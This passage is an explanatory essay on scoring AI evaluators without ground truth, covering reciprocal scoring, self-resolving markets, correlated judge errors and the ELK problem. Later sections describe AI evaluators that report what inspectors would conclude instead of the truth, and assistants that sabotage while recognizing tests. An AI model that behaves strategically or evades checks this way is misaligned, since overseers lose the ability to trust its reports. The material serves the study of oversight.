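If the reference has all the information the first evaluator had and makes the best use of it, the last term averages zero. The evaluator's expected Brier score is then the reference's expected score plus the average squared difference between their forecasts. The shop can therefore rank evaluators by that difference without waiting for outcomes. But if the evaluator and the reference both forecast 2% when the true risk is 20%, the difference is zero even though both are badly wrong.

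### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) develops this kind of comparison for human forecasters. The method divides forecasters with strong track records into separate groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. It is meant for questions that no outcome can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. A similar question is what a script would have done if it had not been blocked.

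A forecaster who expects the other group to work carefully and honestly should give her own best estimate, because that is also her best guess at theirs. However, everyone could also agree perfectly by answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if a prize requires all the answers to match and everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the work. In practice they use a median, which one diligent person in a group of twelve would hardly change, so the method depends on most of the group being diligent.

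Another problem is that a forecaster who is the only one to have read a crucial report scores better by ignoring it, because the other group's forecast won't reflect it. Using large groups whose members share what they find reduces this incentive. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants and 17 superforecasters to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the online participants to three groups, each with a different rule for winning a bonus. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

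| Group | Basis for the bonus | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Outcome scoring | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Closeness to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as outcome scoring (p = 0.40) and better than the lottery (p = 0.001). On the full range of each person's forecasts, outcome scoring did somewhat better (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring therefore seems to motivate people almost as well as outcome scoring does. But the superforecasters were much more accurate than everyone else and had their own bonus for matching the outcomes, so the experiment does not show what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

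A second study came closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Only their forecasts without a new policy could be compared with actual deaths, and those were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September. In a survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

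### A market that settles itself

A reference that knows more than the person it scores is a better substitute for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market around this idea:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier predictions, combines them with some private information and gives a new probability.
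2. After each prediction, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last prediction becomes the reference, because the last participant has seen all the others.
4. The organizer pays a flat fee to the last few participants and pays everyone else according to how far they moved the prediction toward the reference.

If a participant changes the prediction from q₀ to q and the reference is r, the payment is

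r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

The payment equals the improvement in the logarithmic score that one would expect if the true probability of harm were r. This is the amount by which the participant reduces the cross-entropy between r and q, which is −r × ln(q) − (1 − r) × ln(1 − q).

Suppose three engineers, Ada, Ben and Cara, assess a script with a 10% starting probability of harm. Each privately runs a different test that gives a warning for 80% of harmful scripts and 20% of harmless ones. A warning multiplies the odds of harm by four, and a clean result divides them by four.

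| Participant | Test result | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Warning | 30.8% |
| Ben | Warning | 64.0% |
| Cara | Clean | 30.8% |

The market closes after Cara, so r is 0.308. Ada's payment is 0.308 × ln(0.308/0.10) + 0.692 × ln(0.692/0.90), or 0.164 units of money. Ben and Cara receive the flat fee. The shop can pay all three without knowing what the script will do.

Suppose Ada's test was clean, so her honest prediction is 2.7%, but she considers misleading the others by reporting a warning.

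| | Expected payment for 2.7% | Expected payment for a false 30.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cara have no tests of their own | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Ben and Cara each run a test | 0.040 | −0.034 |

Without tests, Ben and Cara would repeat Ada's number, and she would earn four times as much from the false alarm as from an honest report. With tests, they would probably move the prediction back down, and Ada would lose money. Ben has only Cara after him, which is not always enough to deter a false alarm, so the shop pays him a flat fee that gives him no reason to lie. If the shop instead scored him against Cara, and his test and Ada's were both clean, he would expect 0.039 for a false alarm and 0.011 for an honest report.

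Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if enough informed people follow each scored participant, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. The proof assumes that participants are rational, care only about their average payment and start from the same beliefs. Each participant's private information must also be at least slightly informative, and independent of the others' once the outcome is fixed. In the shop, independence means that Cara's test is no more likely to miss a harmful script that Ada's test missed than one that Ada's test caught.

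Independence is the hardest condition for AI evaluators to meet. Suppose the three tests are copies of one test and nobody realizes it. A single false warning then counts three times and raises the prediction to 87.7% instead of 30.8%. Ada would earn 0.953 for that prediction, almost six times as much as in the first example.

Participants might also agree to ignore their information and all give the same answer. This is an equilibrium too, because anyone who departs from the agreed answer loses money. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that participants would earn nothing, because if everyone repeats the previous prediction, each logarithm is ln(1), or zero. Only the first participant would gain, even in a market of a hundred. If all three engineers agreed on 50%, Ada, who goes first, would earn 0.51 for moving the prediction there from 10%, compared with the 0.07 she could expect from honest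 testing. The others may still prefer zero if running a test costs more than it earns, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly effort for future work.

They also report no experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so much longer than expected that the researchers settled the market at its final prices. The review points out that the market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets.

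### Critiques of critiques

With AI evaluators, a judge can examine another judge's reasoning as well as its answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. It hypothesizes that judging a critique is also easier than writing one, and that the same holds at every further level. If so, a person who could not check a long proof might still be able to check a critique of a critique of it.

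They tested this on 32 graduates, using exam questions with known answers. A critic read two people's answers and gave a verdict. A second-level critic read two such critiques as well as the answers, and so on. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques, 91% at the second level and 94% at the third.

Some of this gain comes from extra effort, since a second-level critique builds on four earlier pieces of work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort. Across five subjects, second-level critiques beat votes among the original answers by 2 to 9 percentage points. Their lead over votes among first-level critiques was smaller, at 4 points in mathematics and 0 to 3 points in the other subjects. Each subject had only 64 questions, so one question was worth 1.6 points, and these leads are weak evidence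 that the second level improves on the first.

People also judged the work of a stronger AI model, Qwen2.5-72B. On harder mathematics questions, they got 44% right alone and the model got 63%. They reached 69% by judging the model's answers, 70% by judging its critiques and 66% by judging its second-level critiques. So people could improve on the model, but judging critiques instead of answers hardly helped. Wen and colleagues had removed the questions that the model always got wrong, where its critiques would be most likely to repeat its mistakes.

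When AI models did all the judging, they usually failed to improve on their original answers. Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer 1.1% of the time when both answers it read were wrong, and Gemma 2 9B did so 13.6% of the time. At the third level, when both critiques they read were wrong, they found it 1.3% and 2.7% of the time. These models are small and old, so current ones may recover more often.

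### A judge that trains itself

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge to train another. A model acting as the judge decides whether a response meets each of several criteria, and a copy of that model scores the reasoning behind those verdicts from 0 to 4. Training rewards the judge for high scores, and no human label affects the reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

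In an earlier design, the copy also answered "yes" or "no", and training that made the judge say "yes" more often made the copy approve more often too. The average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. With the 0-to-4 score, the reward rose by a similar amount and accuracy improved from 72% to 79%.

Liu and colleagues argue that even the improved version can go only so far without an outside anchor, because the reward may keep rising after it has stopped tracking accuracy. They therefore monitor training with 100 prompts whose labels people have verified. If A is the judge's accuracy on these prompts and e is the copy's average scoring error as a share of the scale, the monitor calculates

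V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

The scoring error counts twice because training compares pairs of scores, and both can be wrong. The best point to stop training is when V peaks, which was around step 130 of 200 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test | Before training | Where the monitor stopped | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria, used by the monitor | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, similar tasks | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
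| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Someone who watched only the judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria would have continued training to the end and got a judge that did worse on the other three tests. The monitor avoided this because the copy's scores became less accurate after step 130. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, however, the late decline was slight, and one measure kept improving. The argument that self-training has a limit therefore has some experimental support, but it doesn't prove when progress must stop.

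The monitor is also imprecise. Its peak reading of 0.742 had a 95% interval of 0.685 to 0.797, and the highest of many noisy readings tends to be an overestimate. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) proposes a stopping test that remains valid however often one checks it. In one benchmark, the test stopped training before an update that exploited a flaw in the reward.

### When evaluators make the same mistakes

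Suppose the shop has two AI judges, each of which misses 10% of harms. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same harms, both miss 10%, and the second judge adds nothing. In general, if each judge misses a share m and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

| Correlation | Share of harms both judges miss | Missed by both, out of 200 harms |
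|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 6.5 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 9 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

The two middle values come from recent measurements. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true and compared the models in pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25, and both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

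Pairing models from different developers, a common remedy, helped little when Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for mixed pairs and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less correlated judge may not help if it is also less accurate. If the shop replaced its second judge with a more unusual one that misses 20% of harms, and the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, 3.2% of harms would still get past both judges.

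Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39. As with the red-team prompts that share a template, the effective number of independent votes is

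9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth four to six votes.

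*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so shared errors may not go away as models improve.

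Most of these tests concern language or general knowledge, but Setia and colleagues tested two harm judges that used the same model with different evidence. Both judges missed the same 18 of 127 harms. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 11 of the same harms. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on chatbots' psychological safety, warns that averaging judges' scores can't remove one judge's leniency toward severe failures, because that leniency carries over into the average.

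A consistency test can expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the method, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because at least one model also rejected the true claim, which made its answers consistent.

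### Who checks the last judge?

If a second evaluator scores the first, we need some reason to trust the second. A third evaluator could check it, but would need checking too. The successful experiments all avoided this regress by relying on something other than another evaluator's opinion. Karger and colleagues' superforecasters earned bonuses based on real outcomes, Wen and colleagues had answer keys, and Liu and colleagues had labels that people had verified.

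The shop can do the same by checking only the last judge against outcomes. Suppose it uses a slow, expensive evaluator as the reference for 10,000 scripts, and an engineer inspects the results of a random 500. If the reference predicted 10 harms among those 500 and the engineer finds 20, the reference is probably understating the risk by about half. Every evaluator that scores well by matching it has the same fault. The shop needs only one set of 500 inspections to test the reference, however many evaluators it scores against it.

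The sample must include scripts that all the judges rated as safe. If the engineer reviewed only the cases where the judges disagree, nobody would find a harm that they all miss. Such harms are hard to find even with random sampling. If 200 of the 10,000 scripts do harm and two judges have a correlation of 0.25, about 6 or 7 harms are hidden among the roughly 9,800 scripts that both judges pass. A random 300 of these would probably contain none, and by the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to 1%, or 98 harms.

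For distant outcomes, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a method called shadowing. Whenever organizers ask forecasters about an event that will take years to resolve, they also ask them to predict another team's forecast, and they can score that prediction almost at once. The paper treats these quick scores as a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they help to predict real outcomes. The shop would compare the reference with outcomes at 30 days and then use it to score one-year predictions, although a good 30-day record would not guarantee that the reference is accurate at one year.

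## Whether an uninformed or dishonest evaluator can pass

Suppose the online shop has scored its evaluator for two years, and the evaluator has passed every test. This record may not show that the evaluator can tell which scripts are dangerous, or that it reports honestly. An uninformed evaluator can pass many tests, and an informed one may report honestly only where somebody can check.

### Calibration without knowledge

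One of the easiest tests to pass compares the number of harms with the sum of the predicted probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a rule that passes it using no information about the cases except whether earlier ones led to harm. The forecaster keeps a running total of its predicted probabilities minus the number of harms so far. It predicts 50% when the total is zero, 0% when it is positive and 100% when it is negative. After the first case, the total is always 0.5 or -0.5. After 1,000 cases, the average prediction is therefore within 0.05 percentage points of the harm rate.

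If harm is rare, this forecaster answers 0% for nearly every script and 100% for the script after each harm. Checking each band of forecasts separately exposes this, because very few of the scripts rated at 100% do harm. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster without knowledge can pass that check too.

They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. The forecaster tries to keep this score close to zero:

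calibration score = Σ (harm rate among cases rated p − p)² × (share of all cases rated p)

The sum runs over every probability p that the forecaster uses. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by working out each prediction in advance, then choosing harm whenever the prediction is below 50% and no harm otherwise. If the forecaster picks its predictions partly at random, Nature knows the odds of each prediction but not which one will come up. The forecaster can then bring its score as close to zero as it likes, whatever Nature does.

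Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a review of the work that followed, give a short proof:

1. Fix the number of cases and allow only whole percentages as predictions, so that the game is finite.
2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could calculate the probability of harm in each case and round it to the nearest percentage. Over enough cases, it would be almost perfectly calibrated.
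3. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, covers finite games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. If a player can do well against every strategy that the opponent might announce, then one randomized strategy does equally well against all of them, with no announcement.

The forecaster's strategy uses only past predictions and outcomes, so an evaluator could become calibrated without reading any scripts. Such an evaluator would be of little use to a guardrail, as would one that always returns the average rate.

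Foster and Vohra point out that a proper scoring rule is good for comparing two forecasters but can't certify one alone, because nobody knows the best achievable score. If every database change had a 2% risk, the average-rate evaluator's logarithmic score of 0.098 would be the best possible. It was a poor score in the earlier example only because the discriminating evaluator reached 0.069.

### Tests that a true expert always passes

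Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to many tests other than calibration. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of cases, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the true probabilities can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

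If a test uses a single script and the true probability of harm is 50%, each outcome occurs half the time. A test that failed the forecaster after either outcome would fail a true expert far too often, so it has to pass anyone who says 50%, including someone who knows nothing.

The proof for longer tests again starts from the case where Nature announces its strategy. The forecaster could then report the announced probabilities and pass as a true expert would, and a version of the minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can also pass without the announcement. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this by itself. Foster and Vohra note that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, and a mixture of tests that experts pass is also a test that experts pass.

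Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit. Their theorem covers any test that true experts are likely to pass and that rejects forecasters based only on the predictions and outcomes so far. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test with almost the same probability as an expert, however much data the tester collects. Shmaya (2008) extended the result to tests that may need infinitely many outcomes to reach a verdict.

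The result changes if the forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start, with a prediction for every possible history. Some tests of complete theories defeat every ignorant strategy because they also use predictions about histories that never happened. Such tests could suit an AI evaluator better than a human one, since the shop can freeze a copy and run it on invented histories. But Foster and Vohra warn that exposing an ignorant forecaster this way can take an extremely large number of cases.

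The theorems prove only that strategies exist for passing without knowledge, and a developer who builds an evaluator in good faith has no reason to use one. But they do show that a pass is weak evidence of knowledge if the test makes no assumptions and doesn't compare the evaluator with others.

### Comparing rivals

The most practical way out is to test several evaluators on the same cases. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each forecaster is calibrated within groups defined by everyone's predictions. Applied to two of the evaluators from the earlier example, the test looks like this:

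| Average-rate evaluator | Discriminating evaluator | Changes | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 200 | 102 | 51% |
| 2% | 1% | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |

Both evaluators are calibrated when the shop tests them separately. In the combined test, the average-rate evaluator is wrong in both rows and the discriminating one is right in both. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do.

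Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why a rival makes such a difference. Suppose a coin toss determines whether 1% or 3% of scripts do harm. Before any outcomes arrive, an ignorant forecaster can say 2%, which is correct for someone who hasn't seen the coin. A rival who knows how the coin landed will say 1% or 3%, and that forecast will fit the outcomes better.

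The comparison can identify an informed evaluator only if there is one. Foster and Vohra's review describes Olszewski and Sandroni's result that all of the forecasters can pass even if none of them knows the truth. Comparing evaluators therefore shows which is better, but not whether the best one is good enough. When harms are rare, even finding the better evaluator can take thousands of scripts.

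### Limiting the theories or the computing power

A tester can also rule out some theories in advance. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows exactly when this makes a reliable test possible. Such a test exists if and only if the remaining theories can be averaged, with some choice of starting weights, so that the average's predictions differ sufficiently from those of every remaining theory. A simple test is then enough, in which the evaluator passes if it gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the average did.

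Suppose the shop assumes all scripts of one kind have the same fixed risk, and the evaluator must name that risk before the first script runs. The outsider starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Of the next 1,000 scripts, 20 cause harm. An evaluator that named 2% passes, because it gave this record about 90 times the probability that the outsider did, while one that guessed 5% fails, because it gave the record about a two-thousandth of the outsider's probability. The rules do not let an evaluator revise its rate after each outcome, since an ignorant evaluator could then keep up with the outsider.

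*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test that gives a forecaster time to learn. The forecaster names a date by which he will have seen enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and he is scored on that prediction. A forecaster who knows the process generating the data passes, and an uninformed one cannot manipulate the test.

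A correct evaluator may fail under such limits if the truth lies outside them. It is reasonable to assume a fixed risk for one version of a coding agent doing routine work, but not if the shop upgrades the agent halfway through or a failing disk causes several harms at once.

Limiting the forecaster's computing power helps less. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test that reads the outcomes as a number followed by its prime factors. When the correct factors appear, the test fails any forecaster that gave them a very low probability. A forecaster that could pass on every sequence without knowledge could also factor any large number, which would break many common forms of encryption. So an ignorant forecaster may need unrealistic computing power to pass such a test, but a log of database harms contains no factoring problems, and fast methods for passing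 ordinary calibration tests already exist. *Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass) also proves a negative result for outcomes generated by an efficient algorithm.

### The diamond in the vault

An evaluator that beats good rivals on thousands of scripts must have some information about them, but it may still answer differently about harms that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defenses and predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. People then choose the plan whose predicted video looks best.

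Some plans would leave the diamond on its stand and others would lead to a theft that the camera does not show, but both kinds produce a reassuring video. The system may need to represent the theft internally to predict that video correctly, yet the predicted video would not show the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts, which are "latent" because the people asking can't observe them.

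The obvious approach is to add a component, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training: a direct translator, which reports what the system has inferred about the vault, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video.

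| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it unseen | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training covers only the first two rows, where the reporters agree. The third is the one that matters for safety.

The shop has the same problem if it trains its evaluator on the results of day-30 inspections. The evaluator may learn to predict whether the engineer will enter a 1 instead of whether the script will lose records. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, extends the comparison to language models, whose "camera" is the process that collects their training text. The paper argues that a model that predicts only observations can still be useful, but that using it directly to choose actions would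 probably require access to the model's information about the world behind those observations. A guardrail helps choose actions, so this warning applies to it.

### Correct feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. An evaluator with no sign that a backup has failed can therefore give an honest answer that is wrong. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also truthful, so rewarding correct answers seems like a good way to train honesty.

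Rewarding correct answers also rewards answers that the examiner will judge correct. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a system learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code is correct. It will then approve code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce such a system whenever the examiner would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data and the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well on that data.

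More data of the same kind does not help, because the shop can't tell from accurate records which kind of system it has. In the same way, accurate records can't distinguish between Bengio and colleagues' two theories, one about harm and one about how harm is recorded.

### What the examiner can detect

Unlike the human simulator, which has no plan to mislead anyone, a more worrying evaluator would give false answers to further its own aims. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to examine what can be learned from testing such a system. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if it finds no sabotage. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it has aims the company would reject.

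| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | What 1,000 clean tests show |
|---|---|
| It sabotages 1% of tasks, whatever the situation | The chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000 |
| It plans ahead and always recognizes a test | Nothing |
| It plans ahead but can't tell tests from real tasks | It had about a 37% chance of passing, and would sabotage about 10 of the 10,000 real tasks |

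In the last row, the assistant has to sabotage at the same rate in tests and in real work. A rate high enough to achieve much would probably get it caught. Testing therefore catches most such assistants and limits how much sabotage the others commit. The figures assume that the assistant gains nothing from honest work. Kovařík and colleagues offer the models as illustrations.

All three rows also assume that the company notices every act of sabotage. Kovařík and colleagues then add harmful actions that the company cannot distinguish from good work. The company can base its release decision only on what it sees, so clean tests, however many, provide no evidence that an assistant doesn't do this kind of harm. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that an evaluation is limited by the examiner's ability to detect harmful outcomes.

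It matters which harms the shop's inspections miss. If they miss a random third of all losses, the other two-thirds will still eventually expose an evaluator that understates the risk. But if the missed third is all the losses of one kind, the record contains no evidence about that kind.

### When a record carries over

A good record on checked cases is evidence about unchecked cases only if the evaluator answers both in the same way. The shop can ensure this for cases it could check but doesn't by choosing which cases to inspect at random, after the evaluator has answered. If it picks 500 of 10,000 scripts this way, the evaluator cannot treat those 500 differently. This method doesn't work for losses that an inspection would not find.

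For those, the shop must rely on an argument about how the evaluator works. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that honesty would carry over. The system must understand the situation to make its predictions, and translating that understanding directly may be the most natural way to answer a question, whereas predicting the inspection also requires a model of the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the wrong kind of system, not that it will. Their theorem covers only training that judges a system by its behavior, so it doesn't apply to methods that examine a model's internal workings.

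The Scientist AI Predictor is meant to have no stake in outcomes, which would remove its motive to answer strategically. But an evaluator can learn to predict the inspection without any motive, and Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI.

Errors in the labels weaken the case for honesty. Suppose one recognizable kind of script loses records 30% of the time, and the inspection always misses the loss. An honest evaluator answers 30% and gets a Brier score of 0.09 on each of these scripts. An evaluator that predicts the inspection's result answers 0% and gets a perfect score of 0. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the examiner makes mistakes that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally will reproduce them. There is also evidence that current models can often recognize a test, so they may treat test cases differently from other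 cases.

The shop can rely less on the argument by making more cases checkable. Christiano and colleagues suggest using cases where one person knows what happened but an observer would not. An engineer could damage a copy of the database in a way that the routine inspection misses, then ask the evaluator about it. An honest evaluator should report the damage if it has the information to detect it, while one that predicts the inspection's result should report no damage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related idea, which is to compare the answers for two worlds that look identical on camera but differ in whether the diamond is safe, since a human simulator must give the same answer for both.

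Better instruments can also make it possible to check old predictions. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. If the shop keeps its evaluator's old answers, it can rescore them whenever it finds a way to detect a loss that its inspections used to miss.

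Neither step works in every case. Christiano and colleagues point out that a system might learn to predict what the best-informed person would conclude instead of what an ordinary observer would. It would then report the engineer's planted damage correctly and give wrong answers only about harms that no person could discover.
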